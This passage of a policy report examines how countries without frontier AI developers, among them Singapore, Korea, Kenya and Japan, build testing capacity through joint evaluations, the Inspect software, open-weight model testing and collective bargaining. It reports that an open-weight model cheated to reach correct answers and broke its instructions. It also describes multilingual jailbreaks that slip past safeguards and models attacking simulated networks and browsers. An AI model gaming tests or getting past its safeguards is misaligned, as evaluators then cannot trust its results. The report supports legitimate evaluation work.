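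India's institute operates as a network of universities and other partners instead of a single laboratory. The country's many languages would give it Singapore's advantage on an even larger scale. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras was India's partner in Singapore's contest, so some of the people the institute needs are already doing this work.

Kenya has announced plans for an institute but isn't known to have opened one. It has been a member of the international network since 2024 and has taken part in joint tests. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* relays a warning that poorer countries could become token members unless they get money and technical staff. Kenya could contribute tests in Swahili, which well over 50 million people speak and which most developers know far less well than English. But it would need to pay people to run those tests regularly,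 which joining an occasional exercise doesn't require.

### What a speciality has brought so far

Developers have noticed the work on languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading American developers, cites a joint test led by Singapore's institute in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026). The brief acknowledges that safety training can be less effective when people write in languages other than English, especially those with little training data. The citation is evidence of influence, but weaker evidence than a fix to a model would be. Anthropic has changed its safeguards in response to British findings, but no such change is publicly known to have followed a finding by any of the eight institutes discussed here.

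Larger institutes use some of the work too. UK AISI took part in the joint tests and publishes results from them. But methods seem to spread mainly from larger institutes to smaller ones. Kim Myung-joo considers Britain the leader in testing frontier models and says his own institute has spent two years trying to catch up.

States find it hard to gain influence by specialising in standards, because the developers also want to write them. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body to agree on how to test frontier models and respond to accidents, which could start work by early 2027. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, objects that a company can't make something a standard just by calling it one, because a standard gets its authority from a public process. Japan has spent years on such processes,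 but in October 2026 Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, told a BBC podcast that Britain should lead on international AI safety standards (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까*). Smith is only one executive, but his choice suggests that a long record of testing models, like Britain's, may count for more than a speciality in standards.

The small institutes have had the least success in getting models before release. Singapore should have had the best chance, but Anthropic's head of policy for the region said it gets no priority access to unreleased models, according to Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government to hold technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Singapore ranks second of 121 countries in its use of Claude relative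 to population, and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic that led a $30 billion funding round in February. If testing skill, heavy use and a major investment can't secure early access, a speciality alone is unlikely to do so.

Korea signed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic between April and June 2026. It was the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Under that agreement, the two sides will share methods for testing high-risk subjects and run tests with the Korean institute's Korean-language questions. Anthropic's agreement covers red teaming of AI agents and misuse in Korean. The speciality helped because the institute had questions the companies lacked. But the terms Lee describes don't include access to models before release.

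These agreements may lead to more access. The companies' first promise to Britain in 2023 was also vague, and regular access took well over a year. Meanwhile, specialised states have to ask for basic warnings. In October a senior Singaporean minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his government and several others were seeking more openness from frontier developers about future threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). A month later Japan was planning to ask American developers for early access to data on software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. Japan's guides may have improved Japanese products, but they hadn't given its government a right to early notice of these flaws.

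### Easy subjects, severe risks and small teams

A cynic would say governments specialise in whatever causes the least trouble. Research grants meet little opposition, and a study of chatbots in Khmer doesn't upset the US government or a favoured domestic company. IMDA's contest used simulated apps, so no company had to explain why its product had failed. Korea kept most of its results secret for over a year, possibly to spare domestic developers.

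Officials at IMDA reply that they moved from testing models to testing apps because most citizens encounter AI through apps. Kim Myung-joo similarly argues in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that a state that has promised its people an AI society must give them somewhere to take the concerns that society creates. These are good reasons, and an easy subject can also be important. But an institute that never publishes anything embarrassing to a company or ministry is probably avoiding sensitive subjects or withholding unfavourable results.

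The more serious objection is that specialising leaves a few other governments to check for the worst dangers. If Singapore studies languages, Japan writes guides and Canada funds universities, all three depend on Britain and the United States to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon. When Britain lost access to new American models in autumn 2026, a state that relied on British results would also have lost its warning of such dangers, without having any say in the matter.

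Supporters of specialising can answer that narrow subjects sometimes bear on severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and describes how people can get around the safeguards against them by using languages that models handle poorly. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents in English but answers it in Khmer, anyone with a translation tool can get the answer. Singapore's published contest results concern passwords and private data, however, so it hasn't yet tested this itself. It might need weapons experts with security clearances to do so, but an ally could supply those more easily than speakers of a dozen Asian languages.

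IAPS records complaints that the larger institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan also concentrate on a narrow area and may neglect fairness, bias and innovation. No institute covers every risk, so whether one leaves something out matters less than whether another institute covers it and will share its findings.

A speciality can also hide a lack of staff. In September 2026 Korea's institute had only six technical evaluators, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). The countries may count staff differently, but that can't explain such a large gap. If the same six people tested all 42 models in 16 months, they had little more than two person-months per model, even if they did nothing else. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year with a much larger team. The Korean tests must therefore have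 been mostly automatic or fairly shallow, though the list of models tested doesn't show this.

Kim Myung-joo acknowledges the weakness and has said repeatedly that Korea must quickly improve its testing. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company ThinkforBL, thinks the country should begin with practical experience. He compares AI safety to blood pressure, which doctors learned when to treat only after long experience and a great deal of data. A country that tries out international standards in real factories and public offices could report which ones work. This is a sensible plan for a small team because it requires patience and willing local companies more than access to unreleased models.

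A small institute could also prove its skill without a developer's permission. Testers in Seoul, Canberra or Nairobi could run cyber tests like the British and American ones on the open-weight Kimi K3, publish their results and explain any differences. They would have to pay for computing, but UK AISI's testing software is free. An institute that came close to the British results would have a much better case for early access. The comparison would also show weaker institutes what they still had to learn.

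## How states without frontier developers share testing and access

A government with six evaluators can make up for some of what it lacks by testing models jointly with other institutes, using their software, downloading open-weight models, or turning to an ally, a developer or a private firm. These arrangements have helped small institutes learn to test models, but none is publicly known to give a small institute regular access to unreleased ones.

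### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments declared that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later their institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by the Canadian government, lists the ten founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China is not a member.

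In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that the ten members stayed the same.

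The network's main practical work is joint testing. In a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. A larger exercise in February 2025 tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

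The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and used English for comparison. The full set had more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language also read them.

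Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and were usually somewhat weaker outside English. The AI grader and the human readers also disagreed about some answers. This can easily happen when a model opens with a refusal and then gives the forbidden advice, because a grader may count the refusal and miss the advice. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture, more thorough checks on the grader's instructions, and clearer guidelines for the human readers.

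So a government that relied on automatic grading in Malay could have got a misleading score without knowing it. That finding is useful, and no single institute could easily have made it in ten languages. But the participants learned more about measurement than about dangerous models, since anyone could already download both models they tested.

A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led again, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its staff therefore got some practice a year before they could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

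The United States belongs to the network but is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. The members have also met in Seoul to continue work on a shared guide to good evaluation, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. A guide can help a Kenyan tester design a better experiment, but it doesn't oblige American or British testers to share what they find in an unreleased model.

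### Inspect

Testers in different countries can compare results only if they run their tests the same way. UK AISI released Inspect, its free testing software, in May 2024, and anyone can change the code.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver controls how the model attempts them, which can range from a single prompt to a long session in which the model can use tools. The scorer marks the result by matching text, running a program or using another model to grade it.

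In one kind of cyber challenge, a model has to find a password hidden on a server. Inspect starts a copy of the server inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the tester's computer. It sends the model its instructions, runs each command the model writes, and returns the output so the model can choose its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches the token limit. The scorer then compares the answer with the real password, and Inspect logs every step for people to read. The tester can usually repeat the test on another model by changing only one setting.

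A public library of ready-made tests for Inspect also saves small teams work. UK AISI built it with outside partners, including Canada's Vector Institute, and anyone can contribute. However, published tests can end up in developers' training data, so a high score may mean that the model was trained on the answers.

Inspect also doesn't supply computing power, secret questions about weapons, or a closed model with its safeguards removed. But it makes its users less dependent on Britain than shared results do. If UK AISI stopped maintaining it, testers in Seoul could keep using the current version and improve it themselves.

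### What open-weight models can tell a government

Small institutes can afford to test open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that one long run on its simulated company network costs about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Building the network costs far more because it takes experts.

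Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score for general ability to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar comparison for cyber skills, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI runs its own cyber tests and updated its estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

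| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out; 93 days by 3 December |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months on simulated networks |

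Raschka's figure is the lowest partly because he leaves out closed models that the public can't use, such as Claude Mythos Preview. The lag he measures also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI's estimate depends on a few close scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171 by October. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. UK AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it didn't adapt its set-up to get their best performance.

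Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches it at cyberattacks on three of UK AISI's new simulated networks, came out on 4 November. From then on, hackers could use a model with similar cyberattack skills without safeguards or a company watching. A government whose testers had examined Mythos 5 at launch therefore had 148 days to prepare.

A government that tested only open-weight models would have started on 4 November. If it had worked as fast as the American centre did on GLM-5.2, it would have finished 22 days later, when hackers had already had the model for three weeks. It would have lost 170 days of warning. With Raschka's 64-day lag the loss would be 86 days, and with a lag of seven months it would be nearly eight months. (Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October, so a tester willing to use a Chinese company's servers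 could have started a little earlier.)

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

A small state can get most of the early warning from British reports on closed models, as long as Britain has access to those models and publishes its findings. It also benefits from testing open-weight models itself, because its staff can remove the safeguards, repeat an experiment and publish an awkward result without asking permission. They would also be testing the models that criminals can run without supervision. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or hazardous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI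 gave it.

States without frontier developers would learn little as ordinary customers about the safeguards on closed models, or about what those models can do without them. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Both models had their cyber safeguards turned off for the test, and ordinary customers cannot get them in that form.

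This approach also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a government that refused to run them would have to use American ones that are about three months further behind, on Raschka's figures. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but it could later reverse that decision.

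### Allies, developers and private evaluators

Britain and the United States signed the first agreement between two testing institutes in April 2024. They promised to share information, exchange staff and carry out a joint test. Britain gained a great deal from this, including joint tests of unreleased models later that year. But it lost access in September 2026, which showed that an agreement between institutes doesn't bind the White House.

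Agreements with developers have the same weakness, and they tend to favour institutes that are already strong. The AI Security Institute has expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement, while South Korea's three agreements aren't known to include access to models before release.

A government can also pay a private firm to test models. One such firm, Irregular, examined GLM-5.3's cyber skills in October. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at some multi-stage attacks and violated its instructions in separate tests. A ministry in Nairobi or Canberra could commission a similar study much sooner than it could hire and train a team. Even the EU AI Office buys help. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside work on AI safety evaluations.

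A government that hires a firm to test a closed model still needs the developer's agreement. The firm may also want work from the developer it is judging. To check the firm's work, a ministry would need at least two or three engineers who could read the logs and rerun some of the tests, and a contract that gave them the right to do so.

### Bargaining as a group

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the largest cloud companies. A coalition of middle powers could demand early access for a shared team of testers, and it would have several things to offer or withhold.

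The group's most obvious source of leverage is its market. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have about 735 million people between them, more than twice as many as the United States. A developer could tolerate a late launch in Britain alone, but would lose much more by launching late in all of them. Keeping the group together would be difficult. If it refused new models until its testers had worked with them for two weeks, a developer could offer one member an early launch and a new office to drop out. Each government would also fear that its companies would fall behind while they waited.

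Computing sites give the group less influence. Bogaart and her colleagues put the American share of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent. The other 18 per cent is spread across all remaining countries, some of which would never join the group. A host country can still ask for testing rights before it approves a new data centre. Its bargaining position may even improve once the centre is built, because the company can't move the building, though it can move its most sensitive work to a site in Texas.

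Developers signed agreements with Seoul partly because it offered them Korean test questions. Other governments might win similar agreements by offering health records or speech in rare languages. Once a company has a copy of the data, though, the government has little left to bargain with, so it would do better to offer new data each year than to hand over everything at the start.

The chip supply chain looks like the group's best asset, but blocking exports to get two weeks of testing would be far out of proportion. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. No frontier developer could do without these products for long. But blocking exports would hurt Dutch and Korean companies first, and the United States could retaliate through trade or defence. ASML's machines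 also contain American parts, and Washington has already used this to restrict where the company sells its machines.

A more realistic plan would be for the members to agree not to buy any new model for public services until a joint team had tested it. This would cost developers some sales without provoking a trade war, and a government that broke the agreement would at least have to explain why it was buying an untested product. It wouldn't help with models that developers don't offer to the members, such as Mythos 5.1.

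Governments find it hard even to agree on a text. In September 2026 leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human control of advanced AI, but France hadn't signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the G7 discussed AI supply chains and sharing information about incidents in 2026, with India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil among the guests. But the G7 is an awkward place to organise pressure on American companies because the United States is a member.

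### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. It notes that others could still join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

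The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They also agreed to create a public collection of testing material, which could include red-teaming instructions, benchmarks and stress test results. They recognised that the international network could make methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. The public collection is probably the most useful promise for a small institute, which could start using the material at once.

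The promise of access is much weaker. Developers would support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives early access only to American and British testers could keep doing that. The declaration doesn't mention testing before release or specify who would decide which evaluators are qualified.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The Paris Call is therefore a plan for sharing methods among willing participants. The governments made no joint threat or offer to the companies, so they have yet to try bargaining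 as a group.

### Whether shared testing produces independent judgement

When several institutes test the same model, their results may not be independent. Suppose three institutes each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. If they use the same questions, settings and grader, they may all make the same mistake, and the chance that all three miss it stays close to 30 per cent.

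This is a real concern because Britain coordinates the network, co-led the three joint exercises and wrote the software. Testers need some uniformity, because they can't tell why their results differ if they change everything at once. After a first identical round, though, each team could write its own questions and choose its own way of getting the model to perform as well as it can. The language exercise came close to this, since native speakers could overrule an AI grader.

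Shared methods have so far made small institutes more independent than they would have been alone. Someone in Nairobi who has run an agent test can read a British report and notice that the token limit was too low. Without that experience, Kenya could only accept or ignore the report. South Korea and the EU AI Office have gained similar experience.

Shared access has progressed much less than shared testing. Other governments still depend on what Britain and the United States choose to tell them about unreleased American models. If developers allowed it, Britain could reduce that dependence by giving trusted members of the network its detailed test logs as well as its conclusions. Those members could then check British findings, and perhaps dispute them, without access to the model. No such arrangement is publicly known.
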